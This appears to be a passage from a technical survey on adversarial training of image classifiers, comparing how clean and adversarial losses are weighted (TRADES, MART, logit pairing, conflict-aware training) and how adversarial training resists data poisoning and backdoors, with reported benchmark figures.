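(sum of clean losses + λ × sum of adversarial losses) / ((m − k) + λk)

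Their main experiments set λ to 0.3, so each adversarial image had 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. When half the batch is adversarial, the adversarial loss gets only 4.8 / 20.8, or 23%, of the total weight. The second column below gives this share for each batch.

| Adversarial images in batch of 32 | Adversarial share of the weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack, 16/255 |
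|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Going from 16 adversarial images per batch to 32 raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3. Kurakin and colleagues therefore chose to make half of each batch adversarial.

So few adversarial images were enough because the attack was a simple transformation. It computed the gradient once and took a single full-sized step towards the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. A network can learn to handle such a step without becoming robust to other changes within the same limit.

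Training on one-step examples gave little or no protection against two iterative attacks. Against a version of the training attack that took many small steps, a network trained this way had 1.5% accuracy at 16/255, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Against the other iterative attack, it had 23.2% accuracy, worse than the ordinary network's 25.9%. The ablation tested each batch composition only against the one-step attack, so it doesn't show whether fully adversarial batches would have done better against iterative ones.

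Kurakin and colleagues also found that some one-step attacks reveal the correct label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses that label to choose the direction of its step. A network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8/255, because it had learned to identify the label from the pattern the attack left. The researchers called this label leaking, and it disappeared when they used attacks that did not depend on the correct label.

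In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure called catastrophic overfitting. During one-step training, accuracy under PGD can fall to nearly zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. They tested one such network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. Training had lowered the loss around the points where the attack landed but left it high in between. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FGSM training produced a network with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

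A fixed step size cannot be the only cause, because Kurakin and colleagues varied the size from image to image and their networks still failed. Some one-step methods are useful. SORA, which adapts the step size during training and adds random variation, reached 18.56% under AutoAttack on the same ImageNet subset.

The two ImageNet experiments therefore do not contradict each other. Kurakin and colleagues found that half a batch of one-step examples was enough for a network to learn to handle one-step attacks. Xie and Yuille measured resistance to a long iterative attack, so only their result is evidence about robustness across the permitted set. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative examples, without benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

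### Penalising clean accuracy

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Penalizing Natural Accuracy* (Chandna, 2022) goes further and trains against clean accuracy. Its naturally penalised (NAP) loss rewards accuracy on adversarial examples and penalises accuracy on clean ones. Theoretical and experimental work on the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness motivated this approach.

The penalty does not have to make the network bad at classifying clean images. The NAP loss contains a term Chandna calls a margin term, which is the correct label's probability on the clean image minus its probability on the altered one. Consider a simplified loss that adds this margin to the adversarial loss. A network that gives the correct label 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 on the altered one has a loss of 0.916 + 0.5 = 1.416. One that gives it 0.4 on both has a loss of 0.916, so the penalty favours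 lowering confidence on the clean image to match confidence under attack. But a network that gives it 0.9 on both has a loss of only 0.105, so the best solution is still to classify both images correctly.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the NAP loss gave 61.5% accuracy against a 60-step PGD attack with 20 random restarts, more than three points above standard PGD training. A variant that penalised clean accuracy on every example also did better than TRADES and MART.

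The NAP loss's advantage under PGD only partly held under AutoAttack, a stronger test. TRADES did better on CIFAR-10, even though its objective includes the clean loss, while the NAP loss did better on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. MART also lost its PGD lead under AutoAttack in the comparison by Levi and colleagues. Chandna found that the NAP loss changed the distribution of the network's confidence on attacked images, but considered the reason for the gain unclear. These results do not give a developer good grounds for giving the clean loss a negative weight instead of leaving it out.

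### The cost and reach of the protection

The loss of clean accuracy remains large in recent experiments. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained an 18-layer network on three datasets, with and without attacks. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the limit used in training. The last column applies the earlier break-even formula to the two kinds of training.

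| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial-only | Robust accuracy, adversarial-only | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.09% | 84.07% | 43.10% | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.42% | 55.62% | 20.10% | 0.50 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 60.40% | 51.50% | 36.76% | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-100, the network lost about as much clean accuracy as it gained in robust accuracy, so the trade improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about half of all inputs. Clean accuracy also fell in a larger network with a wide 28-layer design, from 95.37% to 86.40% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.38% to 60.24% on CIFAR-100.

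Clean accuracy fell much less in a test on text. Hou and Liu trained the language model BERT to sort news articles by topic and attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. Training against attacks with the loosest limit on word changes lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.1%. It raised accuracy under test attacks with the same limit from 7.9% to 23.3%, so the model still misclassified most attacked articles.

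The protection is also narrow. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained at 2/255 had 79.28% accuracy against attacks of that size but 28.68% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues also saw accuracy drop sharply on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, once the attack slightly exceeded the size used in training. Training at 8/255 does protect against weaker attacks, because the larger permitted set contains the smaller ones, but at 1/255 the network trained this way had 80.27% accuracy, compared with 86.80% for one trained at 1/255. Dai and colleagues' image-warping result showed that an attack of a different kind can do much more damage.

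A developer who knows only the largest likely attack could vary the limit on attack size during training. Hou and Liu found that drawing the limit at random gave 87.59% clean accuracy and 39.21% robust accuracy at 8/255. Compared with training at 8/255 alone, clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher and robust accuracy was 3.9 points lower.

They also built a network that takes the attack limit as an extra input, and trained it on a range of limits with additional weight on clean images. With that input set to 8/255, it had 87.44% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy, both higher than the adversarial-only network's. The gain cannot be credited to the clean images, because the network also had 4.6% more parameters and trained on several attack sizes. But the result is a counterexample to the idea that a network best resists the attacks used in training only when clean images are left out.

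## Training data that may have been tampered with

The clean loss is useful because training images normally resemble the images the model will be used on. If someone poisons the data by altering the training images before the developer collects them, the "clean" loss is measured on altered images, and lowering it can make the model worse on real ones. Adversarial training often limits the damage.

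### What poisoning does to the clean loss

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) explains that poisoning attacks differ in their aims. An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen image, and a backdoor makes it misclassify any image that carries a trigger, such as a small patch. Developers can detect an availability attack by testing the model before they release it. Targeted attacks and backdoors are harder to notice, because accuracy on other images stays normal.

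The attacker in an availability attack may own the images. For instance, a social media company could add invisible changes to its users' photographs so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a useless model. Researchers call such images unlearnable examples.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) show in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that the clean loss can be very misleading. They changed every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8/255 per pixel and kept the correct labels. After ordinary training, an 18-layer network correctly classified 99.99% of the altered training images but only 6.16% of the originals. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 6.25%, lower than the 10% expected from random guessing.

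Fowl and colleagues attribute this to the features that the changes add. If pictures of dogs contain faint features that networks associate with cats, a network trained on them learns to associate those features with dogs, and then labels real cats as dogs. When the researchers relabelled the altered images to match the added features, test accuracy rose to 75.69%.

This explanation may not cover every poison. Another common explanation is that the changes create a shortcut, a simple pattern that identifies each class. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, consider the shortcut explanation incomplete. Linear classifiers, which can use only simple patterns, still reached more than 30% test accuracy after training on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, while deep networks fell to as little as 10%. Some effective poisons also lack a pattern that a linear classifier can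 separate.

The damage depends heavily on how many images the attacker alters. When Fowl and colleagues left 20% of the CIFAR-10 images untouched, ordinary training on all the images reached 88.23% accuracy, compared with 87.90% for training on the untouched images alone, so the poisoned images added almost nothing but did no harm. Availability attacks therefore mainly threaten developers whose whole dataset comes from an altered source.

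### Why the adversarial loss still limits the error

Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 that adversarial training on tampered images limits the loss on the originals. Their argument has three premises:

1. The attacker leaves every label correct.
2. The attacker moves each image by a distance of at most ε.
3. The developer trains against all changes of up to ε, using the same measure of distance.

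Let x be an original image and x̂ its tampered version. Distance is the same in both directions, so if x̂ is within ε of x, then x is within ε of x̂. The original image therefore belongs to S(x̂), the set of permitted changes around the tampered image. The highest loss in that set cannot be lower than the loss at x, so

L(x, y) ≤ L_adv(x̂, y)

Lowering the adversarial loss on x̂ limits the loss on x, even though the developer never sees x. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.01 on the tampered image and 3 on the original. The clean loss on the dataset is 0.01, which leaves training almost nothing to correct, while the adversarial loss is at least 3, which leaves a large loss to reduce.

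Adding a clean loss weakens this guarantee. Let M be the weighted average (1 − q) × L(x̂, y) + q × L_adv(x̂, y). Cross-entropy is never negative, so L_adv(x̂, y) is at most M / q, and

L(x, y) ≤ M / q

With equal weights, a training loss of 0.2 guarantees only that the loss on the original data is at most 0.4, and if the adversarial loss has no weight, there is no guarantee.

TRADES also includes the clean loss, but its penalty protects in a different way, by limiting how much the network's output can vary within S(x̂), which contains the original image. If the network labels the tampered image correctly and its output barely changes nearby, it also labels the original correctly.

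The guarantee has practical limits. PGD only approximates the highest loss, and the inequality concerns the training images, so accuracy on new images still depends on how well the network generalises. The inequality may also fail if the developer's limit, ε, is smaller than the attacker's, and the bound becomes loose if ε is much larger. Matching the attacker's full limit secures the guarantee, but a developer may not need to go that far. Tao and colleagues tested an ℓ2 attack limit of 0.5 and got the best accuracy with training limits between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the poison.

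### Tests against six availability attacks

Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, all of which changed each pixel by at most 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer network on unaltered test images.

| Changes to the training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial-only training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Produced by a specially trained network | 15.76% | 82.84% |
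| Towards a wrong class, different for each image | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Towards the correct class, different for each image | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| Towards a wrong class, same for the whole class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| Towards the correct class, same for the whole class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| Random pattern, same for the whole class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training kept accuracy within 2.4 points of its level on untampered data, and exceeded it in two cases. Training with random noise of the same size gave between 10.52% and 63.36% accuracy on the poisoned datasets, so the defence depended on searching for harmful changes. Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training reached 83.01% accuracy against their own poison, while none of six other defences, including several kinds of data augmentation, exceeded 24.61%.

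The protection lowers accuracy by 9.4 points if nobody has tampered with the data. The earlier break-even formula applies here if q is the probability that the whole dataset is poisoned. The break-even probability is 9.44 / (9.44 + 68.48), or 12%, for the second attack in the table, and 27% for the third, which does less damage to ordinary training.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy much more on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues cite a 50-layer network whose accuracy fell from 76.13% with ordinary training to 47.91% with adversarial training, on unpoisoned data. Even if a poison reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero and did not affect the adversarially trained network, adversarial training would be worthwhile only if the probability of poisoning exceeded 28.22 / 76.13, or 37%.

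A developer with some trusted images may not need to estimate this probability. An ordinary network trained on a fully poisoned dataset does so badly on real images that testing it on the trusted ones would reveal the problem. The developer could then switch to adversarial training only if the network fails the test. This does not work for targeted attacks and backdoors, which leave overall accuracy intact.

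### Simulating poisoning during training

For those less visible attacks, Geiping and colleagues keep the structure of adversarial training but change its inner step. The usual inner step alters an image to raise the loss on that same image. Theirs alters some images so that training on them would make the network misclassify others. For each batch, the method

1. splits the images at random into a "poison" group and a "target" group;
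2. picks wrong labels for the target images and runs a known poisoning attack, which alters the poison group to push the network towards those wrong labels;
3. trains the network on both groups with the labels they had in the dataset.

In training against targeted poisoning, the target images stay unaltered, so the objective combines an adversarial loss on the poison group with an ordinary loss on the target group. The average share of images in the poison group, s, acts as the weight on the adversarial loss.

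In one test, an attacker altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255, and the developer retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Each success rate comes from 20 attacks.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Simulated poisoning, s = 0.25 | 90% | 91.24% |
| Simulated poisoning, s = 0.5 | 70% | 89.83% |
| Simulated poisoning, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.64% |
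| Adversarial-only training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Adversarial-only training, 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% |

At s = 0.75, simulated poisoning stopped 18 of the 20 attacks and ordinary adversarial training stopped 19. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but the two methods differed in clean accuracy by almost 11 points. For simulated poisoning, changing the weight from equal groups to a three-to-one split lowered the attack success rate from 70% to 10% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

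Two filters that remove suspicious images did even better, stopping every attack while keeping clean accuracy above 91%. However, Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, which a real developer would not know. Filters also struggle when attackers poison a large part of the data. Both forms of adversarial training took 30 to 43 minutes, compared with eight minutes for undefended training.

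Networks trained against one strong poisoning method also resisted several others, so the simulated attack does not have to match the real one. For example, the success rate of a different attack on networks trained from scratch fell from 69.5% to 10%.

### Poisons designed to defeat adversarial training

The guarantee against availability attacks fails if the attacker makes larger changes than the developer trains against. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) poisoned training images with changes of up to 32/255 and tested the effect on networks trained against changes of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 85.14% to 56.52%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 51.71% to 0.57%. Robust accuracy on the poisoned training images was above 95%, so a developer who looked only at training results would have thought the network excellent.

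The poison had almost the same effect on TRADES, which ended with 56.51% clean and 1.66% robust accuracy. Including the clean loss made little difference, because both methods searched too small a region around each image. Raising the perturbation limit in training to 16/255 restored adversarial-only training to 67.36% clean and 44.25% robust accuracy. Most of the remaining drop in clean accuracy came from the larger limit, since the same training on untampered data reached only 67.94%.

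Including some unpoisoned images improved clean accuracy more than raising the limit did, but improved robust accuracy less. With 20% of the images unpoisoned and the limit still at 8/255, the network had 80.57% clean and 37.92% robust accuracy. Training on the unpoisoned images alone gave 73.98% clean and 35.15% robust accuracy.

A poison can also do damage even when the guarantee's premises hold, because the guarantee covers only clean accuracy. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) altered CIFAR-10 images by at most 8/255 and trained against changes of the same size. AutoAttack accuracy fell from 46.99% to 35.44%, but a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would have missed the drop, because clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%.

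They explain the effect with a variant of Tsipras and colleagues' distribution of strong and weak features. Each weak feature has a mean of η in the direction of the correct label, which the attacker raises to η + ε. Training against changes of up to ε in effect subtracts ε again, so the classifier relies on the weak features just as an ordinary classifier would on untampered data, and is just as easy to attack. In this example, the developer must train against changes of η + ε to make the classifier ignore the weak features.

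A training limit of 2ε is enough to extend the guarantee to robustness for any dataset. An input attacked at test time is within ε of its original, and the original is within ε of its tampered version, so the attacked input is within 2ε of the tampered one. In practice, a smaller increase worked. Adversarial-only training on the poisoned images at 14/255 gave 80.00% clean and 48.63% AutoAttack accuracy. TRADES at 12/255 did almost as well, with 79.63% and 47.83%. Here too, the training limit mattered more than whether training included a clean loss.

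The same comparison of limits applies to targeted attacks. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) argues that a poison can make an adversarially trained network misclassify an unaltered target only if the poison's perturbation limit exceeds the one used in training. If the attacker can also alter the target at test time, a poison of any size may work.

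### Recent evaluations

Tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm that the defence works well against older poisons and less well against some newer ones. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* reports adversarial training at 4/255 on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Training on clean data typically gives about 85% accuracy in this setting. Accuracy was between 79.94% and 85.84% for five of the poisons and 72.41% for a sixth. It fell to 51.09% for robust error-minimising noise, a poison designed to withstand adversarial training, and to 12.20% for a poison that changes one pixel per image.

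These two failures do not contradict the guarantee. A large change to one pixel exceeds a small per-pixel limit. Robust error-minimising noise needs a larger limit than the one the developer uses in training, and Zhang and colleagues found that the noise became less effective as the training limit approached the noise's limit.

A smaller loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its poisoned data reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original data. That implies a baseline of 96%, apparently from ordinary training. If so, part of the gap would exist without the poison, because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy.

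Other defences search for harmful changes that are not confined to a pixel limit. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) look for combinations of blurring, colour changes and other image transformations that raise the loss of a network already trained on the poisoned data. These transformations probably disrupt the pattern the network has learned. Training on the transformed images gave 80.0% accuracy on one poisoned version of CIFAR-10, compared with 77.29% for randomly chosen transformations. But random transformations did better on two poisons that the search had not used.

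### Backdoors

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises several experiments in which networks trained to resist some adversarial attacks became more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. This may happen because adversarial training favours features that survive small changes, such as a conspicuous trigger. The bound for availability attacks does not apply to a visible patch, which changes a few pixels by far more than the usual limit.

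How well adversarial training protects against backdoors depends on the changes made to the training images. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested several threat models in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. They found that training on spatially altered images gave notable protection against common patch triggers, and that training on a hybrid of threat models gave satisfactory protection against a wider range of backdoors.

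Geiping and colleagues also found that the trigger simulated in training has to resemble the attacker's. Their attacker added a small patch to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 69.89% of test images when the patch was a noisy pattern and on 79.68% when it was a logo. Training with random noise patches reduced the success rate to 29.77% for the noisy pattern but only to 66.06% for the logo. Training with patches cut from other images reduced both rates to about 26%, and clean accuracy stayed above 91%.

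## The clean loss as natural-data term

When a developer can trust the training data, the clean loss measures the accuracy most users will see, and many robust training methods keep it in the objective. The oldest of these methods add a second classification loss, computed on adversarially altered images. Later ones instead add a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Both kinds still lower clean accuracy, and recent work tries to recover it by changing how the two terms interact.

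### Half-and-half training and logit pairing

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy combined the two label losses in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With x′ as the image after one FGSM step, their loss was

0.5 × L(x, y) + 0.5 × L(x′, y)

This loss does not compare the two outputs. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the clean image and 0.60 on the altered one has the same loss as a network that gives it 0.77 on both, although the first is much more sensitive to the attack.

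Logit pairing, which Harini Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, penalises the squared distance between the logits on the clean image and the logits on the altered one. Versions differ in the label loss used with this penalty. Xie and Yuille kept clean images in the label loss when they tested pairing on ImageNet. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a version whose label loss uses only altered images, so the clean image affects training only through the penalty.

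### Deriving TRADES

TRADES is derived from splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error. The argument is simplest with two labels, +1 and −1. The network computes a score f(x) and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The answer is correct when y × f(x) is positive, where y is the true label.

To train against both kinds of error, TRADES replaces each error count with a smooth function that is never lower than the count. One such function is

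φ(t) = log₂(1 + e^(−t))

which equals 1 at t = 0, is larger than 1 for negative t, and stays positive for positive t. A clean error means that y × f(x) is zero or less, so the average of φ(y × f(x)) is at least as large as the natural error.

For the boundary error, suppose the network is right on x and wrong on some permitted version x′. The scores f(x) and f(x′) then have opposite signs, or f(x′) is zero, so their product is zero or less. Multiplying the product by a positive weight β does not change its sign. This gives

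robust error ≤ average of φ(y × f(x)) + average of the maximum of φ(β × f(x) × f(x′)) over x′ in S(x)

The first term is a clean loss, and the second is the penalty, which depends only on whether the two scores agree. Zhang and colleagues prove a more refined bound of this type and show that no other bound is tighter for all data distributions and all classifiers at once.

With more than two labels, TRADES uses cross-entropy for the first term and the KL divergence between the clean and attacked outputs for the second, and it moves β outside the penalty:

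L(x, y) + β × maximum of KL(output on x, output on x′) over x′ in S(x)

The practical version loses part of the guarantee. If an attack lowers the correct label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the prediction changes but the KL penalty is only 0.0008. If the probability starts at 0.9, the penalty for changing the prediction is at least 0.37. The penalty therefore protects an image only if the network is confident about it, and the clean loss is the term that trains the network to be confident.

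### Changing the weight

At β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. Papers usually set β to 6 on CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues trained a wide 34-layer network using TRADES with β set to 1 and 6, and compared the results with those of adversarial-only training and logit pairing. They limited perturbations to 0.031 per pixel.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
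| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 48.11% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial-only | 86.82% | 52.87% | – |
| CIFAR-10, logit pairing | 85.55% | 54.59% | – |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 52.64% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES, β = 1 | 62.37% | 25.31% | 22.24% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial-only | 60.90% | 27.46% | – |
| CIFAR-100, logit pairing | 59.75% | 28.94% | – |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES, β = 6 | 56.50% | 30.93% | 26.87% |

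On each dataset, every step down the table lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under PGD. With a penalty weight of 6, TRADES has lower clean accuracy than adversarial-only training, although only TRADES has a clean loss. Including a clean loss therefore does not guarantee high clean accuracy, because a heavy penalty can outweigh it.

Ordinary training of the same network gave 95.80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.76% on CIFAR-100, with no robustness. According to the break-even formula, applied to the AutoAttack results, ordinary training is best on CIFAR-10 if attackers alter fewer than 13% of inputs, β = 1 is best between 13% and 45%, and β = 6 is best above 45%. On CIFAR-100 the two thresholds are 42% and 56%. The usual weight of 6 therefore suits a developer who expects attacks on about half of all inputs or more. It is also not always the most robust setting. When Pang and colleagues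 added generated images, a weight of 4 gave better results than 6 on both measures.

### A penalty compared with a second label loss

The worked example from the first section shows why a penalty behaves differently from a second label loss. The network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 on the altered one. Let each image's score be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the other label, and suppose for simplicity that training can move the two scores independently. One step of gradient descent changes them by the following amounts, multiplied by the learning rate:

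| Objective | Clean score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss + adversarial loss | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| Clean loss + KL penalty, β = 1 | −0.13 | +0.50 |
| Clean loss + KL penalty, β = 6 | −1.31 | +3.00 |

Two label losses push both scores up. The KL penalty pulls the scores together by raising the attacked score and lowering the clean one. At a weight of 6, its downward pull on the clean score is 14 times as strong as the upward push from the clean loss, so the network's confidence drops on an image it already classified correctly.

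The targets also differ. A label loss on the altered image reaches its minimum only when the correct label has a probability of 1. The penalty reaches its minimum when the network's outputs on the clean and altered images match, so if the network gives the correct label of an ambiguous clean image a probability of 0.6, the target under attack is also 0.6. This can help because the network does not have to be certain about a distorted version of an unclear image.

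The penalty does harm when the network misclassifies the clean image. If the correct label has a probability of 0.2 on the clean image and 0.1 on the altered one, the penalty pulls the attacked output towards 0.2, which is still an error. *Robust Alignment* lists this as a weakness of TRADES. To reduce the problem, MART multiplies the penalty by one minus the correct label's probability on the clean image. The factor is 0.8 in this example, but only 0.1 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. MART also computes its main label loss on the altered image, so training still pushes the output for a badly classified image towards the correct label.

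### Taking the target from a second network

Cui and colleagues avoid the downward pull by using two networks. A natural network sees clean images and learns from the clean loss. A robust network sees the altered images and learns to reproduce the logits that the natural network gives for the clean versions. The objective is

squared distance between the two networks' logits + clean loss of the natural network

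The two networks train together, so the natural network can adjust towards outputs that the robust one can match. Only the robust network is used after training. It has no label loss and learns the labels entirely through the natural network.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, Cui and colleagues added a cross-entropy loss for the robust network. Removing this loss raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.50% to 57.55% and lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 88.35% to 88.22%. A likely reason is that the cross-entropy loss pushes the robust network's logits to keep growing, while the distance term pulls them toward the natural network's logits.

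Cui and colleagues attribute the benefit to the information in the natural network's logits. Given a picture of a dog, a natural network may assign a substantial probability to "cat", which is a reasonable confusion, but almost none to "truck", while the label contains only "dog". The result is not an argument against clean losses in general, because the natural network still trains on one. Cui and colleagues do not specify whether the extra loss used clean or altered images.

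Under AutoAttack, the advantage over TRADES is mostly in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the robust network had 88.22% clean and 52.86% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 84.92% and 52.64% for TRADES at a weight of 6. On CIFAR-100, it had 70.03% and 27.05%, compared with 56.50% and 26.87% for TRADES. Its lead in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 2.08 points under PGD but only 0.18 under AutoAttack.

Cui and colleagues also added the TRADES penalty, at a weight of 6, to the two-network objective. On CIFAR-10, this lowered clean accuracy to 81.98% and raised AutoAttack accuracy to 53.14%, which is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than 96% of inputs. On CIFAR-100, the penalty gave 60.43% clean accuracy and 29.34% AutoAttack accuracy, and the threshold is 81%.

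### Gradient conflict

Another line of work keeps a single network and looks at the gradients of the two losses. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way. Suppose a network has two parameters, and that the gradients at the current point are

clean loss: (1, 0)

adversarial loss: (−2, 2)

The angle between the two gradients is 135°. Their average, which half-and-half training uses, is (−0.5, 1). A small step of size η against the average changes each loss by −η times the dot product of that loss's gradient with (−0.5, 1). The adversarial loss falls by 3η, but the clean loss rises by 0.5η. The clean loss gets worse despite having half the weight, because the adversarial gradient is longer and points partly the other way.

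Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measure the conflict between the clean and adversarial gradients by multiplying their lengths by one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This measure is at most half the squared distance between the gradients. For small attacks, that distance grows at most in proportion to the attack limit, so doubling the limit quadruples the upper bound on the conflict.

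An upper bound does not prove that the conflict itself grows, but Xue and colleagues also observed growth when they trained a simple classifier to separate handwritten ones from twos. They could calculate the worst attack exactly in this case, and the conflict rose almost in proportion to the square of the limit. However, their measure of conflict is above zero whenever the gradients are not perfectly aligned, even if they mostly agree, and it also rises when the gradients get longer without changing direction.

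The clean and adversarial gradients can conflict even when training has gone well. Xue and colleagues give the extreme case of two exactly opposite gradients, where an equally weighted sum can be zero and training stops. But the weighted gradients also cancel at any minimum of a weighted sum of the losses. If neither gradient is zero, they point in opposite directions and no small step can lower both losses, so the remaining choice is which one to favour.

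### The conflict-aware rule

Conflict-aware training replaces the fixed weight with a rule about angles. The developer chooses a target cosine γ, such as 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37°. At every step:

1. If the angle between the two gradients is larger than the target, the method adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial gradient to bring the result to the target angle from the clean gradient.
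2. If the angle is already smaller, the method follows the clean gradient alone.

In the two-parameter example, the rule adds 4.67 times the clean gradient and gets (2.67, 2). A step against this vector lowers the clean loss by 2.67η but raises the adversarial loss by 1.33η. With γ = 0.8, the step raises the adversarial loss whenever the gradients are more than about 127° apart. At smaller angles above the target, it lowers both losses. Setting γ to 0 in the example would give (0, 2), which lowers the adversarial loss and leaves the clean loss unchanged.

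In the reported CIFAR-10 results, conflict-aware training gave much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack. An 18-layer network trained this way with γ = 0.8 had 86.59% clean accuracy, 74.42% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and 35.17% under AutoAttack. Training with equal weights gave 82.39% clean accuracy and 47.03% under PGD. At γ = 0.9, the conflict-aware network had 90.09% clean accuracy, 70.21% under PGD, and 24.72% under AutoAttack.

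When Xue and colleagues raised the attack limit from 8/255 to 32/255, accuracy under PGD fell only from 74.42% to 70.33%. A limit four times as large should lower accuracy far more, so PGD probably failed to find images that would have fooled the network. Their AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10 cover only conflict-aware networks, so they don't show whether the method beats equal weighting under this stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, they plot both methods under AutoAttack, and conflict-aware training did better, but by a smaller margin than the PGD results on CIFAR-10 suggest.

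The method also needs the two gradients separately at each step. The 2025 version of *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* therefore recommends it for large models mainly when developers train only a small added module.

### Making the penalty act in one direction

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, found that the gradients of the clean loss and the penalty in TRADES point against each other in many layers. Their explanation matches the calculation with the two scores. The distance between the outputs shrinks usefully when the attacked output moves towards the clean one, but it can also shrink when the clean output moves towards the attacked one, which is not useful.

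Their method blocks the second with a stop-gradient, which treats the clean output as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient. In the example with a weight of 6, the attacked score would still rise by 3.00, but the clean score would rise by 0.10 instead of falling by 1.31.

The full method, asymmetrically representation-regularized adversarial training (AR-AT), combines a label loss on clean images, a label loss on adversarial images, and a penalty on the distance between the network's internal features for the two. It also has a small predictor network that estimates the clean features from the adversarial ones, and it keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images. Waseda and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the average cosine between the gradients of the label losses and the penalty.

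| Parts added to the basic penalty | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93% | 48.89% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% | 48.57% | 0.68 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35% | 51.34% | 0.14 |
| Stop-gradient and separate normalisation | 85.51% | 51.46% | 0.59 |
| All three | 86.29% | 52.40% | 0.52 |

The stop-gradient alone removed the gradient conflict but did not improve accuracy. Separate normalisation alone raised both clean and robust accuracy, while the gradients stayed almost unrelated. Gradient conflict therefore cannot be the main cause of the lost accuracy in this network, although removing it added 1.2 points of clean accuracy once normalisation was separate.

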